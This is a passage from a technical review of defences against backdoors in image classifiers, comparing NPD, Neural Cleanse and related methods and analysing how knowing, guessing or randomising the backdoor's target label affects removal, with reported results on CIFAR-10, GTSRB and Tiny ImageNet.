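The defence of Wei and colleagues uses a penalty of this form, applied to whichever wrong class the backdoored model outputs for the altered image. They tested it with the VGG19 network on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The defence cut the success rate of the Input-Aware attack from 76.69% to 0.01%, and clean accuracy stayed above 96%. But the share of triggered images classified correctly also fell, from 22.35% to 11.34%, so most triggered images ended up in a class that was neither the target nor the true one.

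Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model on correctly labelled images containing it, did much better on this measure. In the same test, the attack's success rate was 0.02%, and the model classified 94.22% of triggered images correctly. The two defences also differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

Using cross-entropy in the outer step can also lower clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, Wei and colleagues kept their search for shared adversarial examples but replaced their outer step with that of ordinary adversarial training, which uses cross-entropy. Averaged over three attacks, clean accuracy fell from about 51% to 37%, while the success rate stayed below 2% for each attack with either outer step. They attribute the drop in accuracy to forcing the model to learn too many adversarial examples. Standard adversarial training also has no separate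 loss on clean images, which could explain part of the drop.

### The neural polarizer

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) combined all three kinds of loss in *Neural Polarizer*. Their defence, NPD, is the forerunner of the class-conditional methods in their 2025 paper and, like them, trains only one small added layer.

The new layer is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. At each position in the image, the network holds a list of numbers, one per channel, and the convolution replaces each number with a weighted sum of the whole list. If one channel responded to fur and another only to the trigger, the layer could multiply the second by zero and leave the first unchanged. Features rarely separate this neatly, and if the trigger excites the same channels as genuine images of class *t*, suppressing those channels also makes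 the model worse at recognising *t*.

In their main test network, PreAct-ResNet18, Zhu and colleagues place the layer close to the output, where there are 512 channels. The convolution therefore has about 262,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole network. They tried other positions and found that accuracy fell when the layer was near the input. They suggest that small disturbances there grow on the way to the output, and that the features are easier to separate deeper in the network.

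Training so few parameters helps when clean data is scarce. With only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, NPD reduced the success rate of LF, an attack with a smooth trigger pattern, to 10.83% and kept clean accuracy at 88.18%. Wei and colleagues, who retrain the whole network, got a lower success rate of 0.30% with 50 images, but clean accuracy dropped to 66.69%.

NPD trains the layer's parameters θ to minimise

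$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda_1 L_{CE}(x_i) + \lambda_2 L_{pen}(x_i+\delta_i) + \lambda_3 L_{boost}(x_i+\delta_i)\Big]$$

where $\delta_i$ is the result of the targeted search on image *i*. The standard version guesses the target as the runner-up class of each image. When the target is also the strongest wrong class, the second part of the boosted loss is identical to the penalty. The penalty then has a total weight of $\lambda_2+\lambda_3$, and cross-entropy on the altered image has a weight of $\lambda_3$.

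Zhu and colleagues checked whether the targeted search mattered by replacing it with untargeted PGD. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after the defence was 8.3% with the untargeted search and 2.0% with the targeted one. Accuracy was slightly higher with the untargeted search, at 91.8% compared with 90.8%.

### NPD with a known target

Zhu and colleagues also tested two variants for a defender who knows *t*. The per-image variant, NPD-TP, searches for a separate perturbation for each image. The universal variant, NPD-TU, looks for a single perturbation that pushes all the training images towards *t*:

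$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\leq\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_t(x_i+\delta)$$

A single change shared across images imitates a fixed trigger more closely. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence. SSBA, one of the attacks, uses a neural network to hide a different faint trigger in each image.

| | Guessed target | Known, per image | Known, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
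| Blended | 0.41% | 0.83% | 0.03% |
| SSBA | 2.77% | 0.83% | 2.46% |
| Trojan | 6.51% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| WaNet | 0.80% | 7.47% | 3.24% |
| Average over eight attacks | 1.62% | 1.23% | 1.02% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.75% | 92.06% | 91.77% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the universal variant suits triggers added to the image and the per-image variant suits triggers that differ between images. Blended and SSBA fit this pattern, but WaNet doesn't. It warps each image differently, yet the universal variant removed more of it than the per-image variant did, and the version with a guessed target removed the most. On Tiny ImageNet, both known-target variants reduced SSBA to 0.00%.

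The higher accuracy of the known-target variants may not be due to knowing the target. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to 0.4 for the standard version but to 0.1 for the variants, so the altered images had a quarter of the weight in the variants. A fair comparison would use the same weights for all three versions.

As written, the formula for the per-image variant also applies to clean images of class *t*. On those images, the penalty lowers $p_t$ while cross-entropy raises it, and with equal weights the two balance when $p_t$ is about one half. A defender should therefore leave these images out of the attack step.

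### What each loss term contributes

Zhu and colleagues tested the terms of the NPD objective separately in 2023, and Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025. The final row of the 2025 results matches the main results for one of the class-conditional versions, so that test probably used that version and not plain NPD. Every row of the table includes the loss on clean images, and the figures are attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

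| Terms added to the clean loss | Blended, 2023 | LF, 2023 | Blended, 2025 | LF, 2025 | Trojan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.63% | 95.90% | 67.24% | 92.43% | 99.97% |
| Cross-entropy | 2.01% | 9.60% | 1.11% | 32.89% | 5.61% |
| Strongest wrong class | 18.28% | 1.06% | 15.17% | 10.64% | 6.81% |
| Target penalty | 98.32% | 0.80% | 8.52% | 2.06% | 1.25% |
| Both boosted terms | 1.73% | 7.63% | 0.19% | 5.29% | 1.44% |
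| All | 0.41% | 0.21% | 0.07% | 1.54% | 0.01% |

Using every term gave the lowest success rate in all five columns. Single terms were unreliable, and the best one depended on the attack. Cross-entropy was best against Blended, and the target penalty was best against LF and Trojan.

The penalty's failure against Blended in 2023 may have come from the guessed target. If the runner-up class is usually not the attacker's class, the penalty pushes images away from the wrong label and doesn't remove the backdoor. Cross-entropy doesn't depend on the guess in the same way, because it pushes images towards their true class. The 2025 version trains against every class as a possible target, and its penalty alone reduced Blended to 8.52%. Neither test used a known target, so neither shows how well the penalty works alone when the defender has the right label. The results also don't include robust accuracy,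 so they don't show whether images that left *t* returned to their true class.

The extra terms can lower accuracy without any benefit. In the 2023 test, training the layer on clean images alone reduced BadNets' success rate to 1.18%. With all the terms added, the rate was 1.26%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.45% to 88.93%.

### Adding agreement with the backdoored model

The loop so far trains against $R_{tadv}$. Training against the tighter $R_{tsub}$ requires a search for images that both models classify as *t*. Wei and colleagues do the untargeted equivalent with a search that raises the true-class loss of both models and lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outputs. This divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when their probabilities don't overlap.

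With a known target, the search would minimise

$$\frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[-\log p_t(x+\delta;\theta) - \log p_t(x+\delta;\theta_{bd})\Big] + \lambda_4\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(x+\delta;\theta),\,p(x+\delta;\theta_{bd})\big)$$

where θ now denotes the purified model's parameters and $\theta_{bd}$ those of the backdoored model. The outer step would apply the penalty $-\log(1-p_t)$ only if the backdoored model also outputs *t* on the altered image. The penalty is enough here because $R_{tsub}$ doesn't count an image once the purified model outputs anything else.

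The agreement term matters less when the target is given. In the untargeted search, the two models could be wrong in different ways, and the divergence term pulls them towards the same wrong class. With a target, if both models give *t* a probability near 1, they already agree, so the defender could probably set $\lambda_4$ to zero.

At the start of training, the agreement term has no effect, even if its weight is large, because the two models are identical and the divergence and its gradient are both zero. Wei and colleagues give the agreement term a weight of 1 and the term that misleads the models a weight of only 0.01. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the second term alone determines the first steps.

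Strictly, this procedure trains on $R_{ts}$, the approximation to $R_{tsub}$ for a defender who doesn't have the trigger.

Searching on both models can make backdoor attacks succeed far less often. When Wei and colleagues kept their outer penalty on Tiny ImageNet but searched for ordinary adversarial examples, BadNets still worked on 28.57% of images and Blended on 69.22%. With shared examples, the figures were 0.27% and 0.02%. Their penalty is zero whenever the backdoored model classifies the altered image correctly, as it does for many ordinary adversarial examples.

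No one appears to have tested the targeted version. Wei and colleagues use the untargeted method in all their experiments, and the known-target variants of NPD have a target but no agreement term. The per-image variant is closer to the targeted version than it first seems, because its formula runs the search on the backdoored model, whereas the formula for standard NPD uses the model with the new layer. If this isn't a slip in the notation, the variant searches for images that the backdoored model puts in *t* and penalises the purified model for agreeing. It would still miss shared examples that are hard to find without using both models in the search.

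### Practical choices

NPD starts with a warm-up of five epochs on clean images only. The new layer begins as an identity function, which passes its input through unchanged, but its batch normalization has not yet collected statistics on the features it will receive. The warm-up probably lets the layer stabilize before the adversarial search begins. Wei and colleagues' method starts from a complete working model and has no warm-up.

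Both groups take five PGD steps per batch. More steps would search *S* more thoroughly, but each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Freezing most of the model doesn't avoid this, because the gradient has to be computed back to the pixels. NPD is still quick because the clean set is small. Zhu and colleagues report about 55 seconds for 50 epochs on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

The step size has to suit the limit. Wei and colleagues use steps of 0.2 per value with a limit of 0.2, so a single step can reach the edge of *S*. Halving the step size raised the average success rate over seven attacks only from 2.51% to 2.68%. Zhu and colleagues use a step size of 0.1 with a Euclidean limit of 3. If each step changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, as their formula implies, it has a length of 5.5, and the projection shortens it to 3. But many programs handle Euclidean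 limits by giving each step a fixed total length. With a length of 0.1, five steps would move the image by at most 0.5, leaving most of *S* unsearched.

Batch normalization needs care throughout the network. During training, it normally uses the current batch's mean and standard deviation, and it keeps running averages for later use on single images. Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an even mixture, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the layer turns a typical clean value of 0 into −0.7. Wei and colleagues avoid this by keeping the backdoored model's stored statistics fixed during training. Freezing the weights isn't enough, because many libraries update the running averages separately.

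The loss weights set the balance between accuracy and protection, and the best values vary. For two of the class-conditional versions, Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to 0.5 on GTSRB, 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet. They say their settings differ between methods according to performance. A real defender can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, so they may not be able to tune the weights as well. With a known target, they can at least run a targeted attack on held-out clean images and raise the weights if the attack still makes the model predict *t* too often.

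## What a right, wrong or random label does

The training procedure assumes that the target label is known. A defender who has to estimate the label may get it wrong, and then the search, the loss and the final check all use a class the attacker isn't targeting. The bound on backdoor success then doesn't hold at all, and the most direct experiment suggests that the training fails too.

### Why a wrong label voids the bound

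Let $R_{tadv}^{(k)}$ be the targeted adversarial risk when class *k* is the target, measured on images from outside class *k*. If the backdoor's target class is *t*, the bound on backdoor success is $R_{bd} \leq R_{tadv}^{(t)}$. The risk for another class *s* does not bound $R_{bd}$.

Suppose a model outputs *t* whenever a patch in the corner is white, and otherwise classifies every image correctly using features that no change in *S* can alter. If *S* allows an attacker to whiten the patch, the attacker can make the model output *t* on every image, so $R_{bd}$ is 100%. But the model assigns every altered image either to its true class or to *t*, so it never labels an image from another class as *s*, and $R_{tadv}^{(s)}$ is zero.

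A defender who chose *s* would not notice the mistake, because a targeted attack toward *s* on held-out images would fail and clean accuracy would be perfect.

Training against *s* can even push images towards the attacker's class, *t*. The penalty $-\log(1-p_s)$ most boosts whichever other class is already most likely. If that class is *t*, the training loss can fall while the model's answer changes from *s* to *t*. Cross-entropy to the true class doesn't have this problem.

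The chance that the label is wrong can outweigh the measured risk. If a defender is 90% sure of the label and measures a targeted risk of 2% for it, the expected backdoor risk could be as high as 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%. Further training against the same label can remove at most 1.8 percentage points of that risk.

### What a set of candidates restores

A defender who is unsure can keep a set *C* of candidate labels. If the set contains *t*, then

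$$R_{bd} \;\leq\; R_{tadv}^{(t)} \;\leq\; \max_{c\in C} R_{tadv}^{(c)}$$

If three candidate labels have targeted risks of 3%, 5% and 12%, the backdoor risk is at most 12%, whichever of them is the target. Adding a fourth label with a risk of 4% leaves this bound unchanged, but adding one with a risk of 30% raises it to 30%. Adding labels never lowers the bound, and how much it rises depends on which labels the defender adds.

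A larger set can still be the better choice. Suppose five candidates contain the target with 98% probability and their highest risk is 6%. The expected backdoor risk is then at most about 7.9%, compared with 11.8% for the single label above.

The set can even include every class. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 images are vulnerable and divide evenly among ten classes. Each class then has a targeted risk of about 4.4%, which is the bound for any single target, while the risk of being pushed into some wrong class is 40%.

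The maximum is valid only if the attacker wants the same class for every image. In an all-to-all attack, images that can reach different classes may all be vulnerable to the backdoor, so the defender has to count every image that can reach any wrong class in *C*. If *C* contains all the classes, this count gives the untargeted risk.

Certified distances shrink in a similar way. In the earlier example of a smoothed classifier, the certified distance from the target was 0.64. Adding a candidate with 3% of the votes reduces it to 0.53, and adding the runner-up reduces it to 0.16, the same as for all classes together. Xin and colleagues also divide the permitted error among the candidates, so the upper limit on each vote share has an error probability of α/2 with one candidate but α/18 with nine. The smaller probability makes the limits slightly looser.

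Training has to divide its effort too. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, train a classifier to resist only the errors that have a cost. For an image of class *y*, their robustness term is based on

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\in\Omega_y} C_{yk}\, e^{-J_k}\Big)$$

where $\Omega_y$ is the set of costly wrong classes, $C_{yk}$ is the cost of each, and $J_k$ is a proven lower limit on the true class's lead over class *k* under any permitted change. Suppose the target has a lead of 2 and a cost of 1. By itself it has a gradient of size 0.12 with respect to its lead. If the defender adds a class with a lead of 0 and the same cost, the target's gradient falls to 0.06, because most of the training now goes into the easier class.

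### Four searches against one backdoor

Zhu and colleagues compared right, wrong and random labels directly in their 2025 paper. They repaired a PreAct-ResNet18 network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a Trojan backdoor, in four ways. All four used the network and training framework of NPD, their defence that adds one layer, and differed only in how they generated adversarial examples.

| Search aimed at | Attack success rate during training |
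|---|---|
| The attacker's target label | Falls and stays low |
| A label other than the attacker's | The backdoor remains |
| Randomly assigned labels | Oscillates |
| No particular label (untargeted) | Oscillates |

Using the attacker's label also had very little effect on accuracy. For comparison, the same attack on the same dataset and network succeeded 99.99% of the time before any defence in the main results, and clean accuracy was 93.47%.

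The defence failed with a wrong label even though every version of it trained the model to classify the altered images correctly. If any kind of adversarial example were enough to weaken the backdoor, this training should have worked whichever class the search aimed at. The failure suggests that changes leading to other classes have too little in common with the trigger.

Oscillation is a serious problem for a defender who can't measure the attack success rate. Clean accuracy may look the same at every epoch, so the defender could stop training when the backdoor happens to be strong, even if the attack success rate is low on average over the whole run.

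Zhu and colleagues don't explain the oscillation. In the untargeted case, the search may find the backdoor's class while the backdoor is strong, since that class is easy to reach. Training would then weaken the backdoor, the search would move on to other classes, and the backdoor could recover until the search found it again. With random labels, the examples aimed at *t* are always a minority, and training on the others may partly undo their effect.

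The comparison covers only the Trojan attack on one dataset, and this attack may be unusually favourable to a targeted search. Zhu and colleagues describe its trigger as a universal adversarial perturbation, so the attacker builds it in much the same way as the defender builds a substitute. A search aimed at the right class is therefore likely to find a perturbation similar to the trigger.

The poor result for untargeted search may also be specific to NPD. In the same paper's main results, two defences that retrain the whole network without a target label did well against the Trojan attack. Wei and colleagues' method reduced the attack's success rate to 1.39%, though clean accuracy fell to 91.64%, and i-BAU reduced it to 0.54%, though clean accuracy fell to 89.29%.

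### Results for other attacks

The nearest thing to a replication is the earlier paper by the same group. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tested NPD with a known target and with untargeted searches, in both cases using either a separate perturbation for each image or one universal perturbation. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after the defence:

| Attack | Known, per image | Untargeted, per image | Known, universal | Untargeted, universal |
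|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.62% | 1.74% | 1.44% | 0.10% |
| Blended | 0.83% | 3.86% | 0.03% | 10.77% |
| LF | 0.08% | 17.24% | 0.01% | 75.42% |
| SSBA | 0.83% | 14.22% | 2.46% | 52.36% |
| Trojan | 0.00% | 11.43% | 0.04% | 38.11% |
| WaNet | 7.47% | 1.41% | 3.24% | 5.98% |
| Average | 1.6% | 8.3% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 84.6% |

Knowing the target label helped most against LF, SSBA and Trojan. The LF trigger starts as a universal adversarial perturbation, which fits the idea that a targeted search works best against such triggers. But SSBA's trigger differs from image to image, so this can't be the whole explanation.

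The target mattered far more for universal perturbations. An untargeted universal search only has to find one change that makes the model misclassify many images. It lowered accuracy by about seven points and often left the backdoor in place.

WaNet is the exception in the per-image comparison. The untargeted search left a success rate of 1.41%, compared with 7.47% for the known target. Zhu and colleagues suggest that perturbing the network in all directions works better here than unlearning one target because WaNet warps the image and has no visible trigger.

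The loss weights again complicate the comparison. The untargeted versions modify standard NPD, so they probably kept its higher weights on the altered images. Even with that advantage, they removed less of the backdoor on average.

The 2023 experiments don't test deliberately wrong or random labels, but standard NPD offers some evidence because it guesses a label for each image, and many of those guesses may be wrong. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, standard NPD reduced the Input-Aware attack's success rate to 5.93%, compared with 0.04% for the per-image version with a known target. The rates for LF were 2.48% and 0.30%. For Blended, guessing did slightly better, at 0.12% compared with 0.18%.

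The defence can still work when the guessed label is wrong for many images. The guess varies between images and changes during training, so some of the adversarial examples probably lead to the target label *t*. If the defender uses the same wrong label throughout, no example is optimised towards *t*.

### How often a random label is right

If the defender draws a new wrong class at random for each image in each epoch, an image from outside *t* gets the true target in each epoch with probability 1/9 on CIFAR-10 and 1/199 on Tiny ImageNet. Over 20 epochs, each such image would get the true target an average of about 2.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 times on Tiny ImageNet. About 9% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 90% on Tiny ImageNet would never get it.

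The 90% of images without the true target can still gain protection, because all the images train the same parameters. The number of useful examples in each update may matter more. In a batch of 128 images, about 13 would have the true target on CIFAR-10, but an average of only 0.64 would on Tiny ImageNet, where just over half of the batches would have none.

With random labels, the defender in effect minimises the average loss over all possible targets. This average can be low even when the risk for one class is high. If *A* is the average share of images that an attacker can push into a randomly chosen wrong class, the share that the attacker can push into *t* is at most $(K-1)A$. With 200 equal classes, a targeted risk of 100% for *t* and zero for every other class gives an average of only 0.5%. With ten equal classes, the same risks give an average of 10%.

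A candidate set improves the odds of drawing the true target, *t*. If the defender draws at random from five labels that include *t*, an image whose own class is not among the five gets *t* about four times in 20 epochs, however many classes there are.

### Random targets in ordinary adversarial training

Random targets also weaken adversarial training when there is no backdoor. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They replaced the usual search with PGD towards a random wrong class in both standard adversarial training, which uses only the altered images, and TRADES, which also trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the two versions.

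| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, usual search | AutoAttack accuracy, random targets | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.52% | 45.94% | Almost +3 points |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 52.32% | +1.07 points |

Random targets therefore lowered robustness by 5.58 points in standard adversarial training but by only 0.76 in TRADES. Clean accuracy rose from 85.10% to about 88% with standard adversarial training and from 84.92% to about 86% with TRADES. Levi and Kontorovich conclude that the loss of robustness brings only a marginal improvement in accuracy. For TRADES, though, the gain was slightly larger than the loss, so a user who cared mainly about clean images might accept the loss.

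Their own method shows the same trade-off. It gives each class a second, "adversarial" class for its altered images, and merges the two when making a prediction. As the targets moved further from the model's natural mistakes, accuracy rose on clean images and fell under attack. With untargeted PGD, clean accuracy was 92.18% and AutoAttack accuracy was 44.13%. Random targets changed these to 95.01% and 40.08%. Always targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability gave 95.67% and 34.42%.

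Levi and Kontorovich nevertheless chose random targets for this method. They wanted varied examples of each adversarial class, and an untargeted search could move an image into the adversarial class paired with its true class, which wouldn't count as an error.

Random targets are weaker in training because attacks concentrate on a few similar classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats usually produce "dog", and that the network's internal features for the two classes are similar. On CIFAR-10, a random target for a cat is "dog" only one time in nine. The attack often can't make the model predict the other eight classes, and the resulting images may teach the model little about the boundary between cats and dogs, which matters most. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack then exposes this weakness because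 its targeted attacks try all nine wrong classes.

Aiming at one random class weakens an attack, but aiming at every class in turn strengthens it. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested a model that had an accuracy of 61.10% under untargeted PGD. Running a separate attack aimed at each class and keeping the worst result lowered this to 56.30%. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the gap, because the untargeted attack did slightly better with 20 restarts of 200 steps than with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, which took far more computation.

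### Why protection against one class may not extend to others

None of these tests covers a model trained against one fixed target and then attacked towards other classes. In a linear classifier, protection against one target need not extend to others. If the defender lowers the constant $b_t$ in the target's score by 1, the boundary with *t* moves further from every image of another class. The distance grows by 0.5 if the weight vectors of *t* and the image's class differ by a vector of norm 2. The boundaries between other classes don't move, so an attacker who could reach one of those classes before can still reach it.

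The same change makes genuine images of *t* easier to attack. An image whose score for *t* was 2 points above its score for another class now has a lead of only 1 point, so its distance to that boundary falls from 1 to 0.5. The targeted risk includes neither effect, because it counts only images from outside *t* that are classified as *t*.

Zhang and Evans's loss has the same limitation. If the cost of an error is zero, its term in the sum is zero whatever the margin, so the robustness part of the loss does not train the network to prevent it. The ordinary loss still penalizes the error on clean images.

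A neural network can still gain some general protection, because its classes share features. If training against *t* makes the network rely less on a fragile texture that also helps an attacker reach other classes, the risks for those classes may fall too. A defender can check this by running targeted attacks toward each class before and after training.

### A known target without adversarial training

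A different kind of defence gives a useful comparison between known and unknown targets. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, repair a backdoored model without searching for adversarial examples. They represent each class by a prototype, the average of its clean images' features at one layer of the network. For an image of class *c*, the vector

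$$V_c = P_t - P_c$$

points from its own prototype to the target's. During fine-tuning, they add a term to the loss that penalises movement of the image's features in this direction. The idea is that a trigger moves features roughly along the same line.

The basic version needs *t*, which they infer with Neural Cleanse, so its label is strictly an estimate. A second version doesn't use the target. It cycles through all the classes and treats each in turn as the target. The table shows the results after each defence, with the averages taken over the attacks in each group:

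| | Attack success, target given | Attack success, all classes | Clean accuracy, target given | Clean accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six attacks with artificial triggers | 1.2% | 0.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Sunglasses | 5.0% | 1.7% | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| Tattoo | 2.4% | 3.8% | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| Face mask | 3.3% | 0.4% | 63.5% | 54.0% |

The last three attacks use a trigger that a person wears in a photograph of their face. Knowing the target made no difference to average accuracy for the artificial triggers, but kept it 8 to 12 points higher for the face triggers. Knowing the target didn't remove more of the backdoor on average. The paper is inconsistent about the data behind these figures. The table's caption describes them as averages over all datasets, while the text first presents them as results on CIFAR-10 and then gives the cycling settings for four datasets.

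Amula and colleagues argue that treating every class as the target does little harm because it mainly keeps the prototypes well separated. Their argument may not apply to adversarial training, where each target requires a new search and the altered images for different targets can require conflicting changes to the model.

Cycling through the labels is also more regular than drawing them at random. On CIFAR-10, the defence trains against each class for three epochs, so every image gets its true target in exactly three of the 30 epochs. With random labels, an image would get its true target 3.3 times on average over the same period, but about 3% of images would never get it.

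The disadvantage is that a full cycle takes 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, even with one epoch per class. Amula and colleagues recommend the version without a target when the defender has little confidence in the predicted label or suspects an unusual mapping from true classes to targets, and the basic version otherwise. For datasets with many classes, they suggest cycling through only the most likely candidates. With five candidates and one epoch for each, a cycle would take five epochs, but it would protect against the attack only if the true target was among the five.

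## Ways to estimate the target label

A defender who doesn't know the target label has to infer it from the backdoored model and a small set of clean images. The defender can reconstruct a trigger for every class and look for a class whose trigger is unusually small. Another option is to run an untargeted adversarial attack on the clean images and count how often the model predicts each class afterward. The method that needs the least compute is to guess a separate label for each image, usually the model's second most likely class. Each method misses some attacks, and training against a wrong label can leave the backdoor in place.

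### Reconstructing a trigger for every class

Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse in 2019. It relies on the shortcut a backdoor creates. In a clean model, it should take a large change to move images of every other class into class *k*, but in a backdoored model whose target label is *k*, a small trigger is enough.

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern *v* and a mask *m*. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces. For each class *k*, the defence uses gradient descent to solve

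$$\min_{m,\,v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_k\big((1-m)\,x_i + m\,v\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j m_j$$

The first term is small when the trigger makes the model classify the clean images as *k*, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger keeps working on nearly all the images. This search therefore fixes the share of images affected and minimizes the change, whereas the universal search described earlier fixed the size of the change and maximized the share of images whose labels changed.

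The result is one mask size per class, and an outlier test then checks whether any is suspiciously small. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 9, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 70, 72 and 80. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Multiplying 7.5 by 1.4826 gives 11.1, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes were normally distributed. The smallest mask is 52 below the median, or 4.7 of these units. Neural Cleanse flags any class more than 2 units below the median, so it identifies this class as the target. If the smallest mask had been 45, it would have been only 1.4 units below, and Neural Cleanse would have reported no backdoor.

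The test uses medians because a single extreme value barely affects them, whereas a very small mask would inflate an ordinary standard deviation, making the outlier somewhat harder to detect. The threshold of 2 can produce false alarms when there are many classes. If mask sizes for clean classes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of those classes would be flagged by chance, or about 0.2 classes out of ten and between four and five out of 200.

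Neural Cleanse is also slow, because it runs a full search for each class. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that it took 846 minutes on Tiny ImageNet, compared with about 7 minutes for NPD. At that rate of just over four minutes per class, including the repair, a model with 1,000 classes would take about 70 hours, even with images of the same size. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Zhu and colleagues measured 896 seconds for Neural Cleanse and 55 for NPD in 2023.

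### When no mask looks small enough

The outlier test assumes that the trigger is small, but the Blended attack's trigger covers the whole image. Mixing in the attacker's pattern at a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a mask of 0.2 on all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, a total size of about 205, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 patch. The clean classes in the example have mask sizes of around 60, so the true Blended trigger would look larger than normal. Neural Cleanse can still sometimes catch Blended, because the search might find a smaller pattern that sets off the same backdoor.

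Neural Cleanse missed Blended in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues found the same in 2025, with the attack still succeeding on 99.76% of images. They also found that Neural Cleanse missed LF, SSBA and Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. Adap-Blend is a variant of Blended in which the attacker uses a weakened trigger in the poisoned data and the full trigger later. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues attributed such failures to Neural Cleanse's search for a minimal change shared across images, which is poorly suited to large triggers or triggers that differ between images.

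The published results conflict, however. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, tested Neural Cleanse with the same type of network, the same dataset, 10% poisoning and the same share of clean data. The table compares attack success rates after the defence in their test and in the 2025 test by Zhu and colleagues:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 2022 test | 2025 test |
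|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 0.83% | 2.01% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.41% (model unchanged) | 1.11% |
| Blended | 0.63% | 99.76% (model unchanged) |
| Input-Aware | 99.24% (model unchanged) | 0.70% |

The two tests agree on only one of the four attacks. The threshold may be part of the reason, because a small difference in mask size can determine whether the model gets a full repair or none. The search results also seem to vary between runs. Both papers by Zhu and colleagues list a Trojan model with identical accuracy and attack success, so they probably used the same model, but the attack's success rate after Neural Cleanse was 51.03% in the 2023 paper and 2.77% in the 2025 paper. A single run that finds no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean.

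Neural Cleanse can also detect a backdoor without removing it. On GTSRB, Zhu and colleagues tested it against FTrojan, an attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequency components. Clean accuracy fell from 98.54% to 96.22%, so Neural Cleanse must have flagged something and retrained the model, but the trigger still worked on every image. Against Adap-Blend, the attack success rate rose from 79.31% to 93.29%. Neural Cleanse may have named the wrong class in these tests, or named the right class but reconstructed a trigger too unlike the real one; the success rates don't show which.

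A successful repair doesn't prove that the estimated label was correct. An all-to-all attack has no single target label, yet Neural Cleanse removed all-to-all BadNets in the 2025 test. Retraining alone may have been enough, because BadNets is fairly easy to remove. Mu and colleagues reduced the same attack's success rate from 94.41% to 3.68% with ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. To measure how well a method identifies the target, researchers would need to report the estimated label as well as the attack success rate after the repair.

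### Counting where untargeted attacks land

The defender can estimate the target label using untargeted attacks, without a separate search for each class. The defender runs untargeted PGD once on each clean image, records the class that the model predicts for the result, and selects the class that the model predicts disproportionately often. The time needed for each image hardly depends on the number of classes.

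Mu and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models with a WaNet backdoor, each with a different target label. In every model, more than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the target label. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would have given about 11%. The target label was also the most common prediction for Blended and for SIG, an attack that adds faint wavy stripes. The results were similar on GTSRB. In all-to-all attacks, adversarial examples from each class were most often classified as that class's target.

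Mu and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on a backdoored model had features closer to those of triggered images than adversarial examples made on a clean model did. With WaNet, the average distance between the features was 15.85 for the backdoored model and 48.13 for the clean one. With Blended, the distances were 75.09 and 124.22. The researchers suggest that an attack on a backdoored model tends to activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, because that is an easy way to change the model's prediction.

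They also prove a version of this for a linear classifier whose trigger adds a fixed patch *P* to every image. If *r* is the adversarial change and $r_\perp$ is the part of it that points along *P*, then

$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|} \;\geq\; \frac{(\sqrt{2}-1)\,a}{\sqrt{(\sqrt{2}-1)^2a^2 + (a+c)^2}}, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}$$

Here *a* is proportional to the squared length of the patch, and τ is the margin by which the model classifies clean images correctly. As the margin grows, *c* shrinks to zero and the bound approaches 0.38. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a random direction typically has a ratio of only about 0.02, so even a bound of 0.38 means the attack has largely found the trigger's direction. The theorem doesn't cover WaNet, which warps each image instead of adding a fixed pattern to it.

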